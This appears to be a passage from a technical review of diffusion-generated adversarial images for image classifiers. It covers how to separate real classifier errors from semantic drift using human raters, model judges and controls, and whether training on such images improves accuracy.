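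The pictures may also not match part of the prompt. Asking for a horse with an unusual shape raised the detection rate from 74% to 86% with DALL·E 2 and from 84% to 98% with Stable Diffusion 2. A rise would be surprising if the shape had changed, so presumably many of these pictures showed ordinary horses and the detectors were right. Only human labels for the same pictures can distinguish those cases from detector errors.

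Sato and colleagues attribute the remaining detections to patterns that networks use and people don't notice. To test this, they trained a classifier on images processed to remove such patterns. Its accuracy on fire hydrants fell from 81% to 24% when the prompt changed all the features, while an ordinary classifier's fell from 97% to 55%. These results fit their explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the ordinary classifier also uses visible clues such as the pavement around a hydrant. The test failed for horses because the special classifier recognized at most 40% of them even in ordinary images.

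They also printed some of the signs and showed them to a Tesla Model 3, which detected 73% as stop signs. This matches the published pictures, which show eight successes and three failures. With 11 signs, the 95% interval runs from 43% to 90%. Most of the successful generators needed a carefully written prompt, but Google Duet needed only the words "stop sign" to draw signs that didn't look like stop signs but that the car detected as stop signs.

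## Telling classifier error from semantic drift

The raw fooling rate combines three kinds of image and leaves out a fourth, in which the requested class is missing but the classifier still predicts it.

| What people see | Prediction | In the raw fooling rate? | Strict definition | Broad definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The requested class | Another class | Yes | Counts | Counts |
| The predicted class | Another class | Yes | Does not count | Does not count |
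| Neither | Another class | Yes | Does not count | Counts if people can name what they see |
| Another class | The requested class | No | Does not count | Counts |

Lin and colleagues' formal definition of natural adversarial examples is the broad one. To score SD-NAE, they used the strict one, which also requires that the picture still show the requested class.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a search produces 200 pictures, and the classifier assigns 90 of them to a class other than the requested one. People find the requested class in 60 of those 90, the predicted class in 22 and neither in 8.

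| Measure | Calculation | Value | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw fooling rate | 90 / 200 | 45% | 38.3–51.9% |
| Verified fooling rate | 60 / 200 | 30% | 24.1–36.7% |
| Drift share of the apparent successes | (22 + 8) / 90 | 33.3% | 24.5–43.6% |

The intervals treat the pictures as independent.

The broad definition adds the 8 pictures that show neither class, if people can name what is in them, which brings the total to 68. It also adds any pictures that drifted among the other 110, which nobody has inspected because the classifier gave the expected answer. Suppose people inspect 22 of those and find one that no longer shows the requested class. That suggests about five among the 110, but the sample is small enough that the number could be anywhere from 1 to 24. The broad count could therefore be anywhere from 69 to 92, and the top of that range is above the raw count of 90.

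Unclear pictures add uncertainty. Suppose the raters can't tell what 12 of the 90 pictures show, nine of which had counted as the requested class and three as the predicted class. The verified fooling rate is then 25.5% if none of the 12 shows the requested class and 31.5% if all of them do. The drift share could be from 30% to 43.3%. Dropping the 12 gives a single figure, but it biases the verified rate unless someone also looks for unclear pictures among the 110. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) handles this better by letting raters answer "Unsure" and reporting the share of those answers separately.

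Choosing suitable photographs removes some ambiguity before the attack. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines a successful attack only for photographs that have exactly one correct label and that the classifier already labels correctly. Otherwise an attacker could claim success by leaving a mislabelled photograph unchanged, or by pushing the classifier towards a second correct label. This definition doesn't cover pictures generated from scratch, but an unattacked picture generated from the same initial noise can take the photograph's place.

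### Drift that the classifier misses

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for the fourth case using handwritten digits. For each digit, their program found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the original to look more like it within a limit on pixel changes. They also altered 50 digits by hand.

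Forty people then labelled the images. Half of the images each person saw were unaltered, and a new label counted only if at least 70% agreed on it. At the largest limit, the program changed the human label of 37% of the digits, and the hand edits changed the label of 88%.

One of the classifiers was mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate under any change within that limit. On the program's 100 images, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time, which would give a raw fooling rate of 4%, but they matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time.

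The predictions of classifiers trained to resist larger pixel changes matched human judgments less often on these images. This affects comparisons of defended and undefended classifiers on pictures that may have drifted. A classifier that keeps predicting "cat" after the cat has disappeared gets a lower raw fooling rate than one that correctly changes its prediction.

This attack is unusually easy on digits because a few strokes can turn a 3 into a 5. A diffusion model that ignores its prompt can produce the same kind of error without any attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if the size of the change is unlimited, any ordinary picture of another class counts as a successful attack when the classifier gives it the original label.

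### When a changed class is the aim

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to change in an image for a classifier to label it differently, so semantic drift is the goal here. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce counterfactual images for a classifier that labels faces by smile and age.

For each label, the program learns new token embeddings from the photographs to which the classifier gives that label. To explain why the classifier labels a face "not smiling", the program partly converts the photograph to noise using the embeddings for "not smiling", then denoises it using those for "smiling". If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, the program tries again from a noisier stage or with a higher guidance factor.

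Jeanneret and colleagues measure success by the flip rate, the share of photographs whose prediction changes, which is the same as the raw fooling rate. Suppose the prediction changes from "not smiling" to "smiling". If the edited face does smile, the classifier is right, so the image is a good explanation but a failed attack. If the face still doesn't smile, the image is a natural adversarial example and a poor explanation.

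In a useful case in between, the edit reveals features that the classifier wrongly associates with a label. This can happen because the embeddings come from the classifier's own predictions, including its mistakes. If the classifier had learned to associate lipstick with smiling, for instance, the edited face might gain lipstick but no smile. People would have to look at the faces to find such cases, because the flip rate doesn't distinguish them from others.

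### What people found when they checked

Researchers who test software have studied label changes more systematically than most developers of attacks. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 paid workers about images from five programs that search for classifier errors. In their terms, an image is valid if people recognize it as something the classifier is meant to label, such as a house number, and label-preserving if people also see the original class.

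An image's realism is a poor guide to whether it still shows the requested class. For photographs of house numbers, people judged 61% to 96% of the images valid, depending on the program that made them, but on average only 38% of the valid images still showed the original digit. Sinvad, which searches the input vector of a generative model, had one of the highest rates of valid images (90%), but only 9% of those still showed the original digit.

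None of those programs used a diffusion model. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar study with Stable Diffusion 1.5, further trained on pictures of teddy bears and pizzas. A genetic algorithm altered the initial noise until VGG19, a convolutional network, mislabeled the resulting image. The table shows the results for the smaller of two starting step sizes.

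| Pictures remaining after each check | Teddy bear | Pizza |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting pictures generated | 100 | 100 |
| VGG19 labels the starting picture correctly | 87 | 73 |
| The search finds a wrong prediction | 86 | 71 |
| Both raters consider the new picture valid | 79 | 70 |
| The picture still shows the requested class | 39 | 65 |

The raw fooling rate, out of the searches that began, was 98.9% for teddy bears and 97.3% for pizzas, but the verified rates were 44.8% and 89.0%. Both classes were tested with the same generator, search method and classifier, so a correction for drift measured on one class may be badly wrong for another. Larger starting steps gave similar verified rates of 52.9% and 86.3%.

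*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that captions an ImageNet photograph, has a language model rewrite the caption, and generates a new picture that follows the photograph's outlines. Only one of 300 randomly drawn pictures no longer matched its original label, compared with 17.3% of the pictures that ResNet-18 appeared to mislabel.

Choosing mislabelled pictures concentrates the drift, but not enough to explain a difference this large. ResNet-18 mislabelled 53% of the pictures. If 17.3% of those no longer matched their labels, they would make up about 9% of the collection, and the random sample should have contained about 28 of them. The two samples must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the questions the workers answered.

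Baresi and colleagues use the 17.3% drift share to reduce their average raw rate for three classifiers from 47.0% to 38.9%. But that share applies only to ResNet-18, the weakest of the three. If ResNet-152 mislabels the same drifted pictures, they make up about 22% of its apparent errors, because it makes fewer errors overall. As classifiers improve, their real errors become rarer but the drifted pictures remain, so the drift share rises.

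### Asking people

The most direct check is to ask people what a picture shows, with a question that allows every answer that matters. Raters asked only "Is this a cat?" can reject a picture but can't say whether the classifier's answer was right. Riccio and Tonella offered the expected class, the predicted class, "Another real-world object" and "No real-world objects", which is enough to separate all three parts of the raw fooling rate. Such a short list still suggests answers, so a rater who is unsure about an odd shape may choose the closest option.

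Raters should not know which pictures come from an attack or which method made them. In *DiffGAN* (2024), three experts judged shuffled, anonymous images from two competing programs. The set should also include unaltered pictures, to show how reliable the raters are. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiment, all raters agreed on the label for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so disagreements about the altered digits were due to the changes in the images.

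The number of raters matters too. Riccio and Tonella used two raters per image and discarded the images whose validity the raters disagreed on. This removed about a quarter to a third of the house numbers and half of Sinvad's 20 ImageNet pictures. The discarded images probably include many of the ambiguous ones that an attack produces.

Baresi and colleagues used five raters and required four to agree. Suppose each rater independently answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. Two raters then agree on 82% of pictures and are both wrong on 1%. With five raters and the four-vote rule, 92% of pictures get an answer, and only about one in 2,000 gets a wrong one. Real raters do worse on deceptive pictures because they tend to make the same mistake.

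Fazlija and colleagues describe the most detailed procedure for screening raters. People first take a colour blindness test and a test of whether they understand the task. Each then rates 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones, with six attention checks mixed in. Across six studies, the researchers invited 599 people and got usable ratings from 346. All those invited had reported normal colour vision beforehand, but many failed the colour blindness test, some apparently through inattention.

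Participants, however, rated how modified an image looked, on a scale from −2 to +2. They rated images from all six attacks, three of which used diffusion models, as clearly less real than photographs. Images from the least noticeable attack averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the photographs in the same study. An image can look altered and still show its class, so these ratings do not measure semantic drift.

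Fazlija and colleagues' statistical method, an equivalence test, would still work for drift. Researchers often want to show that an attack causes no more drift than ordinary generation, but a non-significant difference doesn't prove that. Suppose people reject 5 of 50 attacked pictures and 3 of 50 ordinary ones. The difference is four percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to 15, so the attack could add no drift or a great deal. In an equivalence test, researchers choose the largest acceptable difference in advance, and an attack passes only if the data rule out anything larger.

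*DiffGAN* estimates the uncertainty in the share of valid images by bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the rated images and recalculates that share. This shows how much the result depends on which images people rated. Bootstrapping can't correct a mistake that all the raters make.

### Asking another model

Automatic judges cost far less than human ones. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of a human study of one attack at about £215, and the cost of having GPT-4o rate one image at less than a fifth of a cent. But automatic judges can miss semantic drift or report it where there is none.

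A judge may share the classifier's weaknesses. In the invented example, if it rejects 20 of the 60 pictures that do show the requested class, it mistakes real classifier errors for drift, and the verified fooling rate drops from 30% to 20%. The search may also have learned to produce pictures that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts half of the 30 drifted pictures, the verified rate rises from 30% to 37.5%.

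Hu and colleagues give the first problem as a reason not to use CLIP as a judge, since a benchmark would then be limited to pictures that CLIP handles well. Their concern is supported by an experiment in which they generated pictures to fool a small version of CLIP in a task with four kinds of vehicle. The pictures also fooled five other versions of CLIP 28% to 63% of the time, and the vision-language models LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL 22% and 35% of the time, respectively. Some of those pictures may have drifted, but the errors of related models are clearly not independent.

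The second problem arises whenever the same model is used in both the search and the evaluation. Zhu and colleagues included a CLIP score in their search for prompts, so a high CLIP score in the evaluation would be weak evidence against semantic drift, and they rightly asked volunteers. SAGE combined several different judges, and people still rejected some of the failures it reported.

Judges also vary in quality. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026), which studies a bias in image generators, compares four vision-language models with human labels on 2,400 generated images. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa,

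$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.47 for the worst model to 0.81 for the best. If chance agreement were 50%, these values would correspond to agreement on 73.5% and 90.5% of images. Among the 90 mislabelled pictures in the invented example, the worst judge would disagree with people on about 24 and the best on about 9. Even 9 disagreements would be enough to distort the smallest group, the 8 pictures that show neither class.

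A judge model whose answers match people's on ordinary pictures may not match them on attacked ones. GPT-4o spotted about 89% to 95% of the altered images from four of the six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested, but only 61% and 29% for the other two, both based on diffusion models. A judge's answers therefore need to be compared with people's on a sample of images from the same attack.

Riccio and Tonella tested simpler automatic checks, which compress and reconstruct an image, then reject it if the reconstruction is poor. These checks accepted every ImageNet picture, including some of Sinvad's that people said showed no real object. The networks had learned the small-scale textures of photographs, and the meaningless pictures contained those textures too. Such a check also does not determine which class a picture shows.

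### Measuring distance

Many attacks limit how far the embedding, the image features or the pixels can move from an unattacked version. Tramèr and colleagues prove that no such distance can stand in for a human label unless it already solves the classification problem. Call a distance $d$ aligned with people's labels if every picture of a cat is closer to all other cats than to anything that isn't a cat:

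$$d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2) \quad \text{whenever } x \text{ and } x_1 \text{ show the same class and } x_2 \text{ a different one.}$$

An aligned distance would let anyone label every new picture correctly by finding the closest labelled example. Building one is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

They illustrate the problem with two altered versions of a goldfinch photo. In one, a pineapple replaces the bird, and in the other, faint random noise covers the image. Both are the same distance from the original, measured by the squared differences between pixels.

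A distance limit can still keep the label correct if it is smaller than the distance to the nearest picture that people would label differently. But that distance varies between pictures, so you can't tell from a set's average LPIPS distance how many of its pictures drifted.

Similarity scores don't even predict well whether people notice a change. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 of them with human ratings, and the best score rarely had a correlation above 0.3. The attack whose images people found most obviously altered came first in a separate ranking that combined eight measures of image quality and variety.

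### Controls

People can label whether an image still shows the requested class, but to determine whether the search caused the error, researchers also need images made without some part of the attack.

| Control | What a comparison with the attack shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same prompt and noise, no search | How many errors the search added | Whether any change of that size would have done the same |
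| Random shift of the same size | The effect of following the classifier's scores | Whether the two shifts changed the picture equally |
| New noises with the same prompt | Whether the search finds errors faster than plain generation | Why the classifier errs |
| Same words in another generator | Whether the error depends on one generator | Whether both generators misdraw the prompt |
| Photographs of the same kind of scene | Whether the error occurs without a generator | Whether the photographs match the generated scenes |

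People have to check the controls as carefully as the attacked pictures. If they remove drifted pictures only from the attack's total, the search looks weaker than it is. Comparing raw rates makes it look stronger than it is, because any drift the search caused counts as success.

The goldfinch photographs show that two changes of the same size can have very different effects. A fair comparison with a random shift would therefore include a second random control, with a shift large enough to change the finished picture as much as the attack does.

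Sampling new noises is the control that takes the least compute, and the figures of Maryam and colleagues show why it matters. Before any search, VGG19 mislabelled 27 of the 100 pizza pictures. The genetic search generated 25 pictures per round and needed 12.5 rounds on average even with the larger steps, so it took more than 300 pictures to find one error. Nobody rated the 27 pictures, and some may not have shown a pizza, but the search would be the faster way to find errors only if most of them were bad.

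In that comparison, Maryam and colleagues generated the starting pictures with a guidance factor of 3.5 but used 1.4 during the search. A lower factor weakens the prompt's influence on the picture, so some of the drift may come from the change in guidance rather than the altered noise. Drawing new noises at a factor of 1.4 would separate the two effects.

Hu and colleagues provide a more extreme case. They generated three-dimensional objects from text and filmed them rotating. ResNet-50 labelled only 21.5% of the unattacked objects correctly. They again measured the attack's success only on objects whose unattacked version the classifier labelled correctly, so its other errors don't inflate the 92.2% success rate.

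### Why the classifier errs

Even when people confirm that a picture shows the requested class, the classifier's error can have several causes, including an unusual scene. Jeanneret and colleagues remark that it is normal for a classifier to mislabel a dog with glasses if it never saw one in training. This error reveals a gap in the training data more than a flaw in how the network processes images. The best evidence for this cause comes from photographs, such as those that Zhu and colleagues found by searching for foggy scenes and animals stretching.

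Artefacts of generated images, such as unnatural textures or lighting, may also confuse a classifier trained on photographs. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that artefacts are unlikely to explain many of their errors, because people recognized nearly all the objects. That doesn't follow, since a person can easily recognize a bird whose feathers have a texture that misleads a network. A better test is to regenerate each photograph from its unedited caption and count the errors. When Prabhu and colleagues passed photographs through a diffusion model without editing them, accuracy barely changed, but their method reproduces a photograph much more closely than generating an image from a caption and an outline does.

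A gradient-based search can add fine texture that people overlook. The errors this texture causes are usually fragile and may disappear when someone resizes or compresses the image, or adds a little noise and then removes it, as happened with about half of the Instruct2Attack images. A search over words is much less able to add such texture.

Overlapping class names can make a correct answer look like an error. In an example from Baresi and colleagues, the program turns a yellow bird blue and treats the label "bird" as unchanged. But ImageNet's labels are kinds of bird, including the yellow goldfinch and the blue indigo bunting. A classifier that changes its answer when the colour changes may be distinguishing between these kinds as it was trained to, even though every rater sees a bird in both pictures.

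The results suggest that something about the original photographs or their classes caused many of the errors. The program made five new versions of each photograph. The classifier mislabelled all five versions for 33.3% of the photographs and none for 24.9%. If each version had an independent 47% chance of causing an error, those figures would be about 2% and 4%. Captions that leave out the exact class could produce this pattern, as could classes that are hard to distinguish from similar ones.

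Broader labels, such as those Hu and colleagues took from WordNet, remove many of these cases. Raters can catch others by also noting whether the predicted label fits anything in the picture. In the invented example, if raters also accept the predicted label for 9 of the 60 confirmed pictures, 51 clear errors remain and the verified fooling rate falls from 30% to 25.5%.

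## Training classifiers on the images found

One reason to search for images that a classifier mislabels is to train it on them. Each image is labeled with the requested class. Suppose a search for "cat" yields 700 pictures of unusual cats and 300 of foxes. Training on the cats can correct some of the classifier's mistakes, but training on the foxes teaches it to call foxes cats. The training also tests the labels indirectly, because if accuracy on real photographs rises afterwards, the good labels presumably outweighed the bad ones.

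### Prompts learned from a model's errors

Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, search for prompts that consist entirely of placeholder tokens. As in the method of Gal and colleagues, each placeholder has a token embedding that the program learns while Stable Diffusion stays frozen. A prompt has five placeholders in their bird experiment, ten in their wildlife experiment and up to 32 for depth estimation, where the model predicts how far each point in a picture is from the camera. The search solves

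$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \sim g(y,\,c_w)}\big[-\mathcal{L}(f(\tilde x), y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(\tilde x, c_w)\big].$$

Here $w$ stands for the learned embeddings, $c_w$ for the prompt they form, $y$ for a label from the training set, $g$ for the generator and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss of the attacked model $f$. The objective averages over labels and noises because this search, unlike SD-NAE, needs a prompt that raises the loss across many of them, so that the same prompt can produce thousands of training images.

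The CLIP term steers the pictures towards the conditions in which the model will be used. It needs either a short description, such as "fog", or roughly a hundred unlabelled pictures. Yeo and colleagues call prompts found with this term "guided adversarial prompts" and those found without it "adversarial prompts".

The learned prompt doesn't name a class, so the label has to come from an existing photograph. For animals, the program takes a training photograph with the animal outlined, has the generator repaint everything around it, and then pastes the animal's original pixels back in. (The ObjectCompose attack lacks this last step.) For depth estimation, an add-on called ControlNet makes the generator follow the depth map of an existing photograph.

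The search still produced images with inaccurate labels. In the wildlife experiment, it added an elephant next to the giraffe. It also added elephants to photographs labeled "background", which means that no animal is present.

Yeo and colleagues dealt with this by changing the loss. Suppose the model chooses among seven classes and, for a picture labelled "giraffe", gives "elephant" 94% and the other six 1% each. The ordinary loss is $-\ln 0.01 = 4.6$. It would be only $\ln 7 = 1.95$ if the model gave all seven classes equal probability, so a search that maximizes this loss would choose the elephant picture. Their search instead minimizes the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities and a uniform distribution, a loss that Lin and colleagues had proposed for attacking detectors of unfamiliar inputs. This loss is 3.96 for the elephant picture and 1.95 for a picture with equal probabilities,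 so adding a clear elephant no longer helps the search.

For depth estimation, *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2025) stops the search once the error reaches a set threshold, which for one of the two models is about three times its error on the original images. The paper also uses SDEdit, which starts generation from a noisy version of the original photograph instead of from pure noise. The project page has a slider that steps through the search, and as the steps increase, the pictures lose detail and follow the depth map less closely.

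Neither measure comes with a count of wrong labels. In some of the wildlife pictures, the animal blends into the scene so well that the published figure has arrows pointing to it. The label is correct because the animal was pasted into the picture, but a person might not find it.

### Does the training help?

The wildlife test uses real photographs from iWildCam, a collection taken by automatic cameras. The training set had 6,000 photographs, and the test photographs came from two locations that were not in it. Each method added 2,224 generated images to the training set. A ResNet-50 reached 72.9% accuracy when the added images came from ordinary prompts, such as "a camera trap photo of" followed by the animal's name, and 84.0% when they came from guided adversarial prompts. An 11-point gain would be very surprising if most of the added images had wrong labels.

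Some of the gain comes from the guidance, which used 256 unlabelled pictures from the test locations. The ordinary prompts used none, so a fairer comparison is with ALIA, an earlier method in which GPT-4 summarizes captions of pictures from the target locations and turns them into prompts. Guided adversarial prompts did better than ALIA's throughout. With fewer generated images, the two adversarial methods lost 1 to 3 points and ALIA lost 9. With few images, even the unguided adversarial prompts, which used no information about the test locations, did better than ALIA's. This suggests that the classifier's feedback is useful by itself, at least when images are scarce.

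Yeo and colleagues also conclude that feedback from a model produces images especially suited to that model, but their results support this for only one of the two models they tried. A vision transformer reached 77.2% with images from its own prompts and 72.6% with images from the ResNet's prompts, slightly below the 73.1% it reached with images from ordinary prompts. The ResNet did about equally well with either set (84.0% and 83.9%).

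The bird experiment used a training set from a collection called Waterbirds, with 1,139 composite pictures in which waterbirds always appear on water and landbirds on land. The test set also includes waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Guided adversarial prompts tended to produce these missing combinations, and they gave the best accuracy when few images were added. Unguided adversarial prompts also fooled the classifier, but when more images were added they did worse than the one-word prompt "nature". Wrong labels are unlikely to explain this, because the program had pasted the original bird into all of these pictures. Yeo and colleagues attribute the result to scenes that look nothing like those in the test set.

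The depth experiments include the control that SD-NAE lacks, a set of training images generated from random embeddings. These embeddings were drawn in the same way as the starting points of the search, so any improvement beyond the control comes from the optimization. The table gives prediction errors for one model (lower is better).

| Images used for further training | Blur, noise and similar damage | Damage that follows the 3D scene | A different set of rooms |
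| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original training data only | 4.93 | 4.79 | 5.38 |
| Prompt "room" | 5.03 | 4.17 | 5.30 |
| Random embeddings | 4.96 | 4.11 | 5.14 |
| Adversarial prompts | 4.36 | 4.02 | 5.12 |
| Adversarial prompts with SDEdit | 4.20 | 3.88 | 4.96 |
| Style augmentation | 4.15 | 3.85 | 5.16 |

The optimization clearly helped in the first column. In the other two, random embeddings alone produced most of the improvement over the original data. Style augmentation, which changes the artistic style of the training photographs without a diffusion model, did about as well as the best attack. The error on undamaged pictures rose slightly, from 2.35 to 2.59 with the SDEdit version.

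SDEdit improved the results in all three columns. Fewer wrong depth labels or images that look more like real rooms could explain the improvement, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Drawing what the classifier is unsure about

Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, train a classifier on generated images alone. Stable Diffusion 1.5 first draws a starting set from the class names. Whenever accuracy on real validation photographs stops improving, the program generates more images and adds them. For the new ones, it pushes each denoising step towards a higher entropy,

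$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the current classifier gives to class $c$ for a preview of the finished picture. Entropy is highest when the classifier can't decide at all. The prompt stays the same, as in InSUR, and a coefficient $\omega$ sets the strength of the push.

The best-controlled test, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compares runs that differ only in $\omega$. All runs end with the same number of images and train for 50,000 steps.

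| Entropy guidance $\omega$ | Accuracy on 5,000 validation photographs | Accuracy on 126,689 held-out photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary images) | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| 0.03 | 66.7% | 68.0% |
| 0.05 | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| 0.07 | 66.9% | 68.7% |

The second column of results is more trustworthy, because the validation photographs used for the first column also determined when the program drew new images and which settings it used. The gain is about six points in both columns. In a related comparison, a training set of 128,000 images, three quarters of them guided, gave 62.7%, while four million ordinary generated images gave 62.3%.

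Real photographs remain much better training data. In longer runs, training on 1.9 million generated images gave 74.3% accuracy, while training on about 130,000 photographs gave 88.5%. The classifier trained on photographs also did better on ImageNet-A, the collection of natural adversarial photographs, with 33.5% against 25.9%. The classifier trained on generated images did better on drawings and other artistic versions of the same classes.

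Guiding generation toward high entropy avoids one cause of drift that the ordinary loss encourages. A clear picture of a fox for the prompt "cat" produces low entropy in a classifier that can recognize foxes, so the guidance doesn't favor it. But the guidance can still favor a blurred animal or an unrecognizable picture, because these also produce high entropy.

Too much guidance lowers accuracy, and Askari-Hemmat and colleagues suspect that the most uncertain images include harmful outliers. Images drifting from their labels could explain the drop, but accuracy could also fall without drift. They also analyse a simple mathematical model in which every label is correct by definition. In that model too, training only on the hardest examples helps up to a point and then hurts, because the classifier gets too few other examples.

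They also track pictures that the classifier got wrong when the program added them. With further training, the classifier learns to give these pictures the expected labels. This is weak evidence that the labels are correct, since a network can also learn wrong labels.

Newer image generators don't necessarily produce better training images. Training on 130,000 ordinary images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave 59.2% accuracy, compared with 52.8% for the same number from the newer Stable Diffusion XL. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues attribute the difference to less variety in the XL images. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports that newer generators need very detailed prompts to produce useful training images.

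### Results from 2026

*Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduces RiskyDiff, which is meant to prevent drift. It conditions the generator on the class name and on a CLIP image embedding typical of the class, which it samples using real validation pictures. A small network discards embeddings that seem unlikely to cause errors. During denoising, one gradient raises the classifier's loss and another raises the CLIP similarity between the picture and the class name.

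They then retrained classifiers on their original data plus the same number of images from each generator-based method: 12,000 for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), 840 for PACS (art, cartoons, sketches and photographs) and 7,200 for NICO++ (objects in different surroundings). The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on real test sets. For PACS, the original training pictures were all art, and the test pictures were cartoons, sketches and photographs.

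| Images added | CIFAR-100 | PACS, other kinds of picture | NICO++, familiar surroundings | NICO++, new surroundings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.4% | 77.7% | 82.9% | 69.6% |
| Blends of training images (Mixup) | 78.9% | 72.4% | 84.2% | 70.7% |
| Same generator, no attack | 79.4% | 74.4% | 83.3% | 70.0% |
| AdvDiffuser attack | 78.8% | 74.2% | 81.5% | 69.4% |
| AdvDiff attack | 78.4% | 74.4% | 80.1% | 69.7% |
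| RiskyDiff | 79.7% | 81.4% | 85.1% | 71.5% |

Training on RiskyDiff's images beat training on ordinary images from the same generator by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 and by seven points on PACS. Some of the advantage could come from the validation images rather than the attack. Keeping the sampled image embeddings but switching off the search for errors would test this.

Yu and colleagues take the accuracy lost after training on AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff images as evidence that those images have wrong labels. This argument fails on PACS, where unattacked images and Mixup lowered the ResNet's accuracy about as much or more. It is stronger on NICO++, where AdvDiff images reduced a DenseNet's accuracy in familiar surroundings from 82.5% to 77.9%, while unattacked images left it at 82.9%. The DenseNet had mislabelled only 19.2% of AdvDiff's images but 39.6% of RiskyDiff's, yet training on RiskyDiff's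 images raised its accuracy to 85.9%. This suggests that more of RiskyDiff's images kept their class. They also resembled real photographs more closely by the FID measure, which could account for part of the difference.

Other recent results differ on how much it helps to target a model's weaknesses. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty Controlled Diffusion Model for Synthesizing Effective Training Data*, control the difficulty of the generated images and report their best ImageNet result with only 10% additional synthetic data. *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026) reports that targeting did not help a model find camouflaged objects. That experiment grouped 4,040 unlabelled real images, identified the groups where the model was least certain, and allocated a fixed number of synthetic images to them. But the generator had produced all the synthetic images beforehand, so the model's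 feedback could affect only which of them entered the training set.

Large gains are also possible without feedback on errors. In *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation*, Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026) condition the generator on image features from networks such as DINOv3 instead of on class labels. This raised accuracy on the 100-class subset by 10.8 points, and with enough generated images the classifier scored two points higher than one trained on the real photographs. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) notes that methods using feedback need considerably more computation because they repeat generation and training.

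### From a gain in accuracy to a drift share

A gain on real photographs, compared with equally many ordinary generated images, shows that the attacked images contained something useful that the ordinary ones lacked. It doesn't show how many of them had correct labels. As a rough model, let $d$ be the drift share of the added images, $b$ the gain in accuracy if all of them were correct, and $h$ the loss if all of them were wrong. The change in accuracy is then about

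$$\Delta = (1-d)\,b - d\,h.$$

With $h = 10$ points, a gain of two points is consistent with no drift and $b = 2$, with 20% drift and $b = 5$, or with 40% drift and $b = 10$. Nobody knows $b$ or $h$ in advance, and both depend on how many real photographs are in the mix and on what the wrong pictures show. A fox labelled "cat" probably does more harm than a meaningless blur. The bird and PACS experiments show that $b$ can be negative, so even a loss of accuracy doesn't prove drift.

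A gain that appears only on generated images is weaker evidence that the classifier has improved. If a search returns foxes for "cat", a classifier trained on the results learns to call such foxes cats. Its predictions then match the prompts more often on the next batch from the same search, so the raw fooling rate falls even though the classifier has become worse. Even with correct labels, the classifier may have learned only the look of images from one set of prompts. When Yeo and colleagues trained depth models on images from prompts of one length and tested them on images from prompts of another, the error was in most cases higher than when the lengths matched. A test set of generated images that people have checked, such as ImageNet-D, removes the problem of wrong labels but not the problem of learning only the look of one set of prompts.

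Training could measure how much drift reduces accuracy if people labelled the images first. One classifier would train on all the images with their requested classes as labels, and a second on the same images with human labels replacing the wrong ones. The difference in their accuracy on real photographs would be the effect of the wrong labels. However, the human labels alone would already give the share of images that had drifted from their requested class.
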